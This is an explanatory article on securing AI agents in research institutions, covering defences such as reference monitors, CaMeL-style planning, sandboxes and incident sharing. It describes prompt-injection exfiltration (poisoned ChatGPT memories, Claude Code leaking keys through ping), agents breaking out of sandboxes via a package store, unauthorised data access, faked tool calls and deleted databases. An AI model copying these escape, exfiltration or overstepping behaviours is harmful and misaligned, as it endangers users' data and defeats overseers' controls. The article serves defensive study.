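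CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has reminded its staff that they remain fully accountable for their digital and physical actions, including those an agent carries out for them. The reminder appeared in a column on agents in CERN's *Computer Security* series. The column advises staff to keep the agent's scope of action as small as possible, define tasks precisely, check results, and be ready to stop the agent at once. It also warns against giving an agent full access to an account by sharing a password and second login factor.

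The column asks staff to talk to their line management before granting an agent capabilities that might affect control systems, accelerators or detectors. This is not a formal approval procedure, because the column doesn't specify who decides or what evidence the manager should ask for. The column is meant to raise awareness, and the security office produced its list of ten risks by checking and editing a chatbot's answer.

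Limiting an agent's permissions protects data better than holding a scientist accountable for the agent's actions. Accountability encourages people to take care and makes clear whom to ask after an accident, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting a dataset or bring the data back. An agent without permission to delete the dataset can't do so, whatever its user overlooked.

Computing centres also have different rules for agents. For example, Arizona bans agents that submit jobs independently, while NERSC accepts coding agents under the user's direction. A scientist with accounts at several centres may therefore use an agent that one centre allows and another forbids. If she keeps one set of standing instructions for it, the agent may have no information about which rules apply after it logs in somewhere else.

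Administrators were still looking for answers in spring 2026. On 19 May, Peter Clapham of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, wrote to the Beowulf mailing list, where people who build and run computing clusters exchange advice. His message, *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?* (Clapham, 2026), asked how others were "covering the risks from AI agentic tools". He introduced the question as "sticking my neck out a little". The email shows an experienced professional turning to his peers because the right practice was not obvious, but it doesn't show that his institute lacked safeguards.

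### What scientists want to check

In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which builds AI tools for science, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 asked them where they would welcome agents, what could go wrong and which safeguards they would need before trusting agents with their own studies.

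Many participants wanted help with time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures, and they wanted to be able to check that work. Several compared AI-generated answers with the original publications, because a confident answer can contain a small error and a search tool might return only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 adds that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed.

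Ai2 groups the concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how the agents operate and how developers evaluate them. Some participants also worried about expertise. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach later.

These concerns overlap with security because a scientist checking a method and an administrator investigating a suspected data leak both need to know which files the agent opened and what it did with them. Ai2 proposes a coding test that would check whether an agent opens files outside its authorised scope as well as whether its code works. Such a test would detect the behaviour described at the start of this section even if the agent delivered a perfect result.

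Seventeen interviews can identify concerns, but they are too few to measure how common those concerns are. If 10% of scientists had a certain worry, a random sample of 17 would miss it about 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷). The sample was not random either, because Ai2 recruited through a network of researchers from its earlier survey work. People who agree to answer repeated questions about AI may be more interested in it than their colleagues, and perhaps better informed. The participants also didn't have to agree on priorities, so the interviews don't show how much convenience scientists would give up for better records.

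### When an agent runs an experiment

Agents can already control laboratory instruments, and a mistake with one may be impossible to reverse. Suppose the materials scientist lets her agent operate a furnace that prepares battery samples. If the agent misreads a unit, it could set the wrong temperature and ruin a rare sample, which she can't restore from a backup as she could a deleted file.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a real system that scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in 2026. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and AutoDNA's agents plan a molecular biology experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it.

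People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner stresses that the paper does not show that a novice could do dangerous work with AutoDNA, or measure how much it would help one. The longer-term worry is that such systems supply practical skill that would otherwise take a user years to acquire.

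The debate about safeguards has focused on human control and screening. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, objects that after setting up an AutoDNA experiment, a person is "not in the loop" and can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of the system's developers, responds that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. The two positions are close, but Chen is describing what the laboratory would need, which doesn't show how well people would use these safeguards. For example, people asked to authorise experiments could develop the approval fatigue that Microsoft's testers exploited.

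In a commentary that accompanied the paper, James Zou separates operational safety from biosecurity. AutoDNA runs the code for its instruments in a simulation before executing it. According to Turner, this might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. The simulation does not assess whether anyone should do the experiment. An experiment can be free of technical errors and still be dangerous, so Zou wants laboratories to screen proposals before work begins. Turner would add access controls, records of who authorised each experiment, and tests of whether the screening works when an agent can take real actions.

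The same gap exists in laboratories that handle nothing dangerous. A simulation could confirm that a furnace can reach the temperature in the agent's plan, but not that the temperature came from a reliable paper. If a hostile preprint led the agent to request a technically valid but useless experiment, running it would still use up the sample.

### Are companies any safer?

Companies share many of these weaknesses. Their developers install public packages, their contractors bring their own laptops, and a small firm may have no security staff. PocketOS lost its database through a credential with excessive permissions, with no federated login or shared cluster involved. Several of the victims in this section are only loosely research bodies. Services Australia is a government agency whose portal researchers use, and Data USA is a joint project of two companies and a group at MIT.

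Nobody appears to have published incident rates that would allow a fair comparison between research communities and other groups. Counts of known incidents are a poor substitute because they also depend on how many agents each group runs and how carefully it looks for incidents. Suppose universities reported 4 incidents in a year and companies reported 40. If companies ran 100 times as many agents, the universities' rate per agent would be ten times higher. But if companies had detected only a tenth of their incidents and universities had detected all of theirs, the rates would be equal. The number of agents in use and the share of incidents detected are both largely unknown.

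The known cases were also discovered in unusual ways. Transluce could study the attempts on data portals because the agents had left records on public websites. OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching its own training runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. If a scientist's agent quietly used a colleague's password, it would leave no such public record, and the university might never look for evidence of it.

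The argument that research communities are particularly exposed is therefore strongest for three features of how they work: portals that must accept strangers' programs, logins that cross institutional boundaries, and clusters that must run unfamiliar code. A research institution can't remove these features without giving up part of its purpose. The Australian government could close an old statistics portal and publish the data elsewhere, but a university can't stop its scientists from running their own code and still have a research cluster. The argument is weaker for public packages and overstretched security staff, which are common in business too.

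## Which defences work, and how far?

A useful agent has to read unfamiliar text, just as a research cluster has to run unfamiliar code. Developers can try to train the model to ignore hostile instructions, or add classifiers that flag such instructions before the model acts on them, which lowers an attacker's chance of success. Administrators can also assume that the model will sometimes request a harmful action, and configure the surrounding system to block it. For example, a file permission applies the same rule however persuasive the hostile text is. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers as probabilistic controls and sandboxes as deterministic ones.

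If an agent reads *k* hostile texts a year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and each success does damage *D* on average, the expected annual damage is *k* × *p* × *D*. Better training lowers *p*, and tighter limits lower *D*. An attacker can raise *p* again by writing a better text, but this cannot give the agent's account access to an archive that the administrator has closed to it.

### The argument for distrusting the model

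*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, argues that security should never depend on the model alone. It compares the model to a program running on an ordinary computer. An operating system doesn't need to know whether a program is honest, because the program has to ask before it opens a file, and the operating system checks each request against its own rules. The paper wants the same arrangement for agents, with four parts:

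- The action boundary is the set of interfaces through which the agent can affect anything worth protecting, such as files, commands, network connections and stored notes.
- The security policy states which actions and data flows are allowed. A user, administrator or developer sets it, and nothing the agent reads can widen it.
- The reference monitor checks every request against the policy and permits or rejects it.
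- The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for all this to hold, including the operating system, the monitor and the policy. The model is not one of them.

Under this scheme, a hijacked model that asks to upload the group's archive does no harm if the monitor refuses. The same rule stops the upload whether an injected instruction prompted it or the model tried it uninstructed. The paper also points out that administrators can inspect explicit rules and tighten them safely. If they remove one permitted action, everything already forbidden stays forbidden, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

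The paper supports its argument with eleven attacks on real products. In one, a hostile document planted an instruction in the stored "memories" of the ChatGPT app for Mac. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak. The paper attributes the leak to three flaws. The app trusted its memory even though outside content could enter it, the app could contact any server, and no rule stopped it from sending private text to one. In another attack, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether a machine is reachable. A hostile instruction in a code file made the agent read secret keys and ping a machine name that contained them. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker.

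These cases show that the flaws exist. The paper argues that better system design would have stopped the attacks, but it reports no test in which the products were rebuilt and the attacks repeated. Its classification also involves judgement, since the account of the ChatGPT attack lists excessive privilege as a cause and the summary table does not. The eleven attacks are not a representative sample, because ten come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose blog is among the paper's listed affiliations.

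Sceptics object that a sufficiently capable agent will break out of any system meant to confine it, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. The paper replies that this confinement was incomplete, because the shared package store could send unchecked requests to the internet and carry messages between sandboxes. This explanation fits the facts, but any escape could be explained in a similar way, since every escape uses some path that lacked a working check. OpenAI's agents found a new way out within about a day of the store's repair. The paper concedes that complete enforcement is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services, which is a good reason to keep the trusted parts small.

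### Where rules run out

Rules work best when somebody can list the permitted actions in advance. The developer of a weather app knows which permissions it needs, so the user can approve them at installation. But the permissions an agent needs depend on a request in ordinary language and may change during the task.

Suppose the materials scientist's policy is "do not share sensitive data". Last year's sample compositions may already be published, while this year's may be in a draft patent. A reference monitor can't apply the rule until somebody has marked each file as sensitive or not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that formal policy languages can't express terms such as "sensitive" and "harmful", and it lists translating ordinary instructions into reliable rules as an open problem. Having a second model write or apply the policy would be convenient, but the system's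 security would then depend on a model again.

A rule broad enough to allow useful work will also allow some harm. If the scientist lets her agent email results to her co-authors, a monitor can check the recipient's address but can't detect that the attachment includes a referee's confidential comments, whereas a well-trained model might. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues for adding classifiers and other probabilistic controls because deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well enough. The newest models have low rates of successful injection, and OpenAI found that product instructions and a product harness could cut break-out attempts more than a hundredfold, so shaping how models behave can achieve a lot.

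Combining several imperfect defences can give less protection than it appears to. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of hostile texts and the model follows 2%. If the two fail independently, only 0.2% of attacks get through both. If every text the model follows also gets past the classifier, 2% get through, the same as with no classifier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers prepared text against each component separately and then defeated both together. It favours letting models do the reasoning and planning while an independent mechanism authorises each protected action.

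### Limits on what the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its present task needs. PocketOS would have kept its database if its token had worked only for web domains. However, somebody has to work out what each task needs, and if they forget a permission, the agent stops halfway. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions for a single task and revoking them straight afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks. Least privilege fails when the agent can do harm with the access it has been given. It also fails when a permission covers a whole tool without limiting how the agent uses it, as with `ping`.

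The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing permanent keys with short-lived credentials that expire when the job is complete. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment will work for another half hour on average, while a stolen SSH key may work for years. On a cluster, however, a simulation may wait in the queue for days and start after its token has expired, so the scheduler needs a separate way to run jobs it has already accepted. Short-lived credentials do little against prompt injection, because the agent holds a valid token while it works and a hijacked agent can upload data in seconds.

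Somebody has to set up a sandbox with every dataset and tool the agent legitimately needs, because the agent can't fetch any that are missing. The sandbox fails if a service it can reach does more than intended, as OpenAI's package store did, or if some tools run outside it. It also can't protect its contents from the agent, including any unpublished data the task needs.

A network allowlist limits an agent to contacting named addresses. This restricts its ability to send data out, which is the third of Willison's conditions for data theft. An allowlist suits a simulation that needs one package store far better than a literature search, because nobody can list every safe website in advance. EchoLeak showed that an approved address may pass data on to an unapproved one, and the Claude Code attack used a channel that the product's approval rules did not cover. An agent can also upload data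 to a code-sharing site on the list unless the filter distinguishes uploads from downloads.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. It resembles the parameterised queries that protect databases.

1. A model that sees only the scientist's request writes a short program in a restricted programming language. The program searches for papers, extracts a measurement from each, runs the simulations and saves a comparison in a named folder.
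2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs it line by line. To extract a measurement, it passes the paper to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels the value with its origin, and the label follows the value into every later calculation.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy. The policy may say, for example, that nothing derived from unpublished data can go to an outside address.

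A hostile preprint can corrupt the value at step 2, but it can't add an upload to a program the first model has already written. The Frontier Model Forum classes this guarantee as deterministic because the interpreter enforces the policy and no model has to detect the attack. The guarantee holds only if the policy and interpreter are correct, and the extracted value may still be false.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. If a simulation fails, the error message may suggest a different setting, but the first model wrote the program without seeing that message. Designers can allow exceptions such as endorsement, which treats a particular piece of untrusted text as trusted for one purpose, and declassification, which releases a particular piece of confidential data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes authorising such exceptions safely as a longstanding challenge. If a person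 has to decide each time, the design also has the weaknesses of human approval.

Labels accumulate as an agent works. When a model summarises ten documents, nobody can reliably tell which document influenced which sentence, so the summary has to carry all ten labels. After a few such steps, nearly everything counts as both untrusted and confidential, and a strict policy blocks the agent's work. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, suggest a related design that keeps material separate from the start by running each tool or skill in a fresh context, with only the data it needs and explicit inputs and outputs.

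### Human approval and protected logs

Approval prompts require attention. If the research agent makes 300 tool calls in a session and the scientist spends 20 seconds on each, she spends 100 minutes approving them. She will probably start clicking without reading, one of the weaknesses Microsoft's testers exploited. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts users passively click through may create the illusion of oversight. Users can also turn approval off, and one of the eleven attacks, on the code editor Cursor, worked only if a developer had done so.

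Asking for approval less often helps, because with only six approvals the scientist spends two minutes and can look at each one properly. The Australian Signals Directorate advises reserving approval for actions where mistakes would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. It also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This rule deals with models that fail to ask, but not with attackers who split a harmful action into small steps.

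Administrators need logs to find and repair harm, though logs don't prevent it. The same guidance recommends isolating agents where they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete audit records. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident logs at every stage of an agent's work. These logs take up storage, and because they may copy private data, administrators have to restrict who can read them.

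A read-only transcript can still be misleading, because it preserves any faked tool calls, like those METR found. Recording actions in the operating system, below the harness, gives investigators a second record to compare with the transcript.

### The research agent, redesigned

The materials scientist's task, comparing published measurements with new simulations, never required access to the group's archive or earlier unpublished results. The redesign gives the agent a separate account that cannot access either, and splits the work into two processes.

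| Part | New arrangement | Cost | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Can read public data and write to one new folder | An administrator has to maintain it | The agent spoils the contents of that folder |
| Reading | A process with web access but no group data passes on only the material, value, unit and source | Caveats that don't fit the columns disappear | A plausible but false value gets through |
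| Simulation | A sandbox without internet access, with a cap on computing time | The agent can't look up an error message | The agent wastes time up to the cap |
| Packages | A read-only store of versions the centre has checked | New software takes longer to arrive | Hostile code that the check missed alters results |
| Notes | The harness stores every note with its source | Notes take up more space | A false note lasts until somebody traces it |
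| Approval | The scientist approves new packages, deletions and anything leaving the simulation sandbox | She has to be available | She approves the wrong item |
| Logs | The operating system and network send records to a machine the agent can't reach | Storage, and limits on access | Administrators learn of some harm only afterwards |

A hostile preprint can still take control of the reading process, but that process has no unpublished results to steal. It can't request them either, because data pass only from reading to simulation. In the earlier three-agent example, the theft succeeded because the orchestrator carried messages in both directions. The redesign also limits what an agent can do without instructions. If a file is missing, the agent can't see another group's folder or use a password to open it, so the job fails and the scientist has to find the file herself.

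Some of the remaining harm falls on other people. If a data portal blocks the reading process, the process could probe the portal for flaws, as agents did at several public services. Restricting the agent to approved publishers and limiting its requests would reduce this risk, but the agent would miss papers published elsewhere. Its searches may also reveal what the group is working on.

False data are harder to stop. A range check would catch a value a thousand times too large, but not one 20% too high. The scientist could require two independent sources for any value that changes her conclusion, but she would then have to discard materials that only one group has measured. A capable agent might also find an unknown flaw in the sandbox. The restricted account would then limit what the agent could do, unless the flaw gave it administrator rights.

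### A test of four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how well four personal agents enforced such limits. The agents were OpenClaw (the original), IronClaw (a security-focused rewrite), Nanobot (which keeps its code deliberately small), and NVIDIA's NemoClaw (which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container). The researchers mostly used recommended default settings and the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The attacker could either send the agent messages as another user or supply a malicious skill. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded what each agent did, and the researchers restored the machine to a clean state before every run.

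They devised 16 attacks and counted each as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table groups the results by the protection tested and omits attacks that did not apply to a product.

| Successful attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
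| Sandboxing of code, settings and credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **All** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

OpenClaw failed every test. All four agents also revealed one user's secret to another and sent unauthorised messages to a third person. A research group that shares one of these agents should therefore assume that any member can obtain what another has told it.

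Sandboxing had the clearest results. The three agents with sandboxes blocked 13 of the 15 attacks in that row, while OpenClaw, which had none by default, blocked none of its five. NemoClaw's container protected the host computer well, but it held users' data, skills and memory together, and all five attacks on their separation succeeded.

The products differ in more than their sandboxes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sandboxing. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, and the researchers switched it on because its documentation recommends this. Some results depend on what counts as a failure. For example, the researchers counted one attack as successful if the agent fetched any web address a user requested, which many people would expect an assistant to do.

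Pirch and colleagues then repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. They conclude that the choice of model has negligible impact on a substantial part of the attacks. That holds for IronClaw, where successful attacks fell only from 7 to 6 with GPT-5.5. But in OpenClaw they fell from 16 to 5, which strongly supports work on models. Two failures had been common to all four agents, but with GPT-5.5, IronClaw withheld the other user's secret and OpenClaw did not send the unauthorised message.

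The lower figure for OpenClaw probably makes it look safer than it is, because the researchers did not adapt their attacks to the new model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal the secret in IronClaw, a simple prompt injection changed the result. With GPT-5.5, five attacks that failed against OpenClaw succeeded against IronClaw. The agents' standing instructions may explain part of this difference, so a buyer can't judge an agent's security from its model alone.

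### How much of the evidence comes from tests?

In their November 2026 review of 98 sources, Truong-Le and colleagues recorded 452 safeguards and 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. The sources had directly assessed only 278 of these pairs.

| Result | Pairs | Share of all 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection | 32 | 5% |
| Partial protection | 107 | 16% |
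| Limited protection | 139 | 21% |
| Not evaluated | 382 | 58% |

"Strong" means that the safeguard addressed the attack's core mechanism and left the attack with little success under the test conditions. The safeguard may still fail against an attacker who adapts. The 5% isn't the probability that a defence works, because the untested safeguards may be good or bad. The mix of sources could also bias the ratings in both directions, since researchers proposing a defence have a reason to show it succeeding, and researchers proposing an attack have a reason to show existing defences failing.

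Most of the 452 safeguards aimed to prevent an attack (about 55%) or detect one (31%). Containment measures, such as sandboxes and least privilege, made up 11%. Another 3% repaired damage, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory, and only two safeguards concerned recovery after an incident. Researchers may write less about containment because much of it is established technology, but the scientist who finds a false value in her agent's notes will still have little agent-specific research to follow. The categories are approximate, since the two people who independently classified the safeguards agreed on the type of control in 69% of the cases they could compare.

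### Official and industry advice

In April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance that sorts the risks of agents into five groups. Privilege risks come from excessive access or stolen identities. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only when the agent starts. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways or obey an attacker. Structural risks arise when a failure spreads through connected agents and tools, and accountability risks when nobody can establish what caused an action. The agencies illustrate these groups with invented scenarios and give no test results for their recommendations. They admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

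The Frontier Model Forum based its June 2026 brief on discussions with security experts. It agrees with the agencies on most practical measures and adds some from commercial products, such as a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials. The Forum describes security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers and users. This is reasonable, since users choose many of the permissions, but the Forum's members are developers and benefit when others share the responsibility.

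| Recommendation | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Train models and filter their inputs | Many attack tests, whose results age as attackers improve | Tests |
| Use sandboxes | 13 of 15 attacks blocked with them, 0 of 5 without | Tests on four products |
| Restrict network connections | NemoClaw alone blocked an arbitrary web request; other products' restrictions had gaps | One small test and known attacks |
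| Apply least privilege | Databases lost at Replit and PocketOS | Incidents and analogy with older systems |
| Use short-lived credentials | Established practice in conventional security | Analogy |
| Separate planning from untrusted data | Protection follows from the design if the policy and interpreter are correct | Reasoning about the design |
| Require human approval | Microsoft's testers often bypassed it | Tests of its weaknesses |
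| Protect logs from the agent | Attackers altered logs in three of four agents | Tests of the problem, analogy for the remedy |
| Use agents only for low-risk tasks | The view of the six agencies | Judgement |

The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile text can manipulate the checker too, so it may be useful as an extra layer but shouldn't make the final decision on a protected action.

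Some defences carry over from older systems better than others. A log on a separate machine is out of an agent's reach for the same reason it is out of any other program's. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent, because its job can change with each request, while a conventional program's job is fixed. The advice to avoid sensitive tasks would also restrict researchers more than many businesses, since unpublished data are central to research. If the materials scientist followed this advice strictly, her agent could collect the published measurements, but she would have to compare them with her group's unpublished results herself.

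## Would sharing incident lessons make agents safer?

Every defence for the research agent costs somebody time, so the cluster's administrators have to choose among them. They could choose better if they knew how agents had already failed at other universities. The argument for sharing such lessons has four premises:

1. Many organisations run the same models, harnesses and tools.
2. The same failures therefore recur in different places.
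3. Each organisation sees only a few of them.
4. Passing on a lesson costs less than learning it again from a new incident.

If all four are true, one organisation's report can prevent incidents at many others. Two founders of AIUC, a company with a commercial interest in security standards for agents, made much the same argument in a column for SC Media. They wrote that when companies keep incidents to themselves, everybody has to discover the same problems separately, and attackers get more chances to exploit a weakness that somebody has already found.

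### Do the premises hold?

Shared components are easy to document. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models. A compromised version stayed on the public Python registry for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. The number of victims was lower, since one organisation may download a package many times, but the attack shows how unrelated organisations can acquire the same weakness within hours. Shared components also change quickly. In a survey of agent projects by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, seven projects released updates at least daily. Two universities using the same harness may therefore have different versions, and a warning about one version may soon be out of date.

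Agent failures look more alike when described in general terms than in detail. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk. But Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* compares the three sets of cyber tests in which agents exceeded their permitted scope, and concludes that different control failures caused them. OpenAI's agents broke out through a flaw in its package store, Anthropic's test machines were online by mistake, and the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Patching OpenAI's flaw would not have helped the other two. Advice to check which real systems a test can reach might have helped all three, but each would still have had to work out how to apply it to its own network.

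A single laboratory probably sees too few failures to learn much from them. If it encounters a particular hazard an average of 0.05 times a month, it has a 55% chance of seeing no incidents in a year and a 12% chance of seeing two or more, the minimum it would need to notice a pattern. Large developers have far more data, but they may not search it. Anthropic found its three break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Sharing helped in this case, although it revealed old incidents and did not prevent them.

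Sharing lessons from an incident can be worthwhile for a community but not for the organisation that reports it. The organisation spends staff time and risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to others. An organisation that considers only its own interests will therefore share less than the community needs.

### How lessons travel now

Outsiders learn about agent failures mainly from company posts, the press and security researchers. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes one attempt to collect these accounts, a ledger kept by the AI security company Manifold Security. The ledger lists publicly reported incidents in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. By 30 October 2026, it had 59 entries, covering July 2025 to September 2026. The definition covers both hijacked agents and actions that nobody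 instructed, but it seems to exclude near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

The median time from the agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. A security control caught 11 of the 59 incidents. Manifold judged that 92% of the core details of the agents' set-up, such as the model version, standing instructions and reasoning settings, were not fully public. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven). So for most of these incidents, a university can't be sure whether it runs the same model as the victim, let alone whether the same thing could happen on its own cluster.

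Manifold has an interest in these results, because companies worried about poorly understood agents are potential customers. It also decided what counts as a core detail and as full disclosure. A bigger problem is that the ledger can include only disclosed incidents. If another 41 incidents from the same period are still secret and take longer to come out than any of the 59, the median delay for all 100 would fall among the ten slowest cases in the ledger. The delay can also include time before a company knows about an incident, so a 70-day delay doesn't mean that the company withheld the news for 70 days. In the Medicare case, most of the delay passed before OpenAI had noticed the access.

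Other counts give very different totals. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), on the open Orca AI Incident Archive, reports 354 security incidents involving AI agents, 127 of which caused actual harm. PointGuard AI (2026), a security vendor, announced its own tracker in February. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counted what four AI developers had disclosed. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, gave the database's total in his NIST talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

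| Count | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security, October 2026 | Public incidents with harmful agent actions the operator did not intend | 59 |
| Orca archive, September 2026 | Incidents, research, policy news, vulnerabilities and threat reports | 354, of which 127 with confirmed harm |
| PointGuard AI, February 2026 | Significant incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities | Nearly 80 |
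| Mitiga co-founder, July to October 2026 | Unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluation at four developers | About 30 disclosed accounts, over 80 by his own tally |
| AI Incident Database, May 2026 | Reports of harm from AI of any kind | 6,173 reports |

The Orca archive's total of 354 includes 70 records about policy and 85 about research, so it is far too high as a count of attacks. PointGuard claims that more than half of its incidents occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, but it published the claim on the 49th day of the year. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), another vendor's list, separates harm to real parties from researchers' demonstrations more carefully. Its warning that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked" applies to every row of the table.

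The two best-known public collections of incidents cover AI in general. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the web for media reports and classifies them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors review them. The OECD's method can cover more incidents with fewer people, but editors can accept cases that no newspaper reported. In practice, both collections depend heavily on the news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that this favours novel or emotive stories over technical failures, and that a report may take months to reach a database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. If an agent deleted a small chemistry department's dataset, the incident would be unlikely to appear in either collection.

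*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why the bias can be so large. An incident has to pass five filters to enter a database: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and fall within its scope. Because the chances of passing each filter multiply, a database will record 33% of incidents that have an 80% chance at each filter, but only 1% of those that have a 40% chance.

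*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) concludes that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how many systems are in use and what share of incidents people report. Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies have to report incidents and researchers can divide the number of incidents by the distance driven. An administrator needs such rates to decide which hazard to tackle first. She can learn from a single case without them, but only if she knows what happened and why. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) finds that independent databases often lack this information.

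Companies also exchange information privately. The Frontier Model Forum runs channels for information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a wider scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, publish preliminary facts within 30 days. These deadlines aren't directly comparable with Manifold's median of 70 days, because Manifold counts from the agent's first action and a company can't report an incident until it notices it.

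### A model with 40 laboratories

To estimate how much difference faster or more effective sharing would make, suppose 40 laboratories run similar agents, and each encounters the same hazard at random, on average *r* = 0.05 times a month. The chance that a laboratory avoids it for *t* months is e^(−*rt*). Without sharing, the chance of at least one incident in 12 months is therefore 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, so we would expect about 18 of the 40 laboratories to have one.

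The laboratories together encounter the hazard twice a month, so the first incident comes after half a month on average. Suppose the victim publishes a fix 70 days later and 60% of laboratories adopt it.

1. Seventy days is about 2.3 months, so the fix appears 2.8 months into the year.
2. By then, 1 − e^(−0.05 × 2.8), or 13.1%, of the laboratories have been hit. That is 5.2 of them.
3. Of the remaining 34.8, 60% adopt the fix and are safe. The other 13.9 are still exposed.
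4. Over the last 9.2 months, each exposed laboratory has a 1 − e^(−0.05 × 9.2), or 36.9%, chance of an incident, which adds 5.1.
5. The total is about 10.4.

| Delay after the first incident | Share adopting the fix | Laboratories hit in the year |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | None | 18.0 |
| 70 days | 60% | 10.4 |
| 20 days | 60% | 8.6 |
| 70 days | 100% | 5.2 |
| 20 days | 100% | 2.3 |

In this example, adoption matters more than speed. Cutting the publication delay from 70 days to 20 spares about two laboratories, and raising adoption from 60% to 74% does the same. Getting everyone to adopt the fix spares about five. At 60% adoption, 7.8 laboratories would be hit even if the victim published on the day of the incident.

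The result depends on how quickly the hazard spreads. If each laboratory met it ten times as often, 32.6 laboratories would be hit with a 70-day delay and 60% adoption. Cutting the delay to 20 days would reduce this to 23.1, while full adoption with a 70-day delay would reduce it only to 27.7, so shortening the delay would help more. In the LiteLLM attack, which was even faster, the infected version was available for three hours, so a report three weeks later could help organisations find the damage but not avoid the download.

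The model also gives a rough idea of how much work sharing takes. Suppose the first victim spends five days on its report and each of the other 39 laboratories spends an average of two days reading it, checking its agents and applying the fix if necessary. That is 83 days of work in total, which prevents 7.7 laboratories from being hit if the delay is 70 days and adoption is 60%. The exchange saves time if an average incident takes up more than about 11 days of a laboratory's work. Rebuilding a lost dataset could easily take longer than that, but replacing one leaked password would not.

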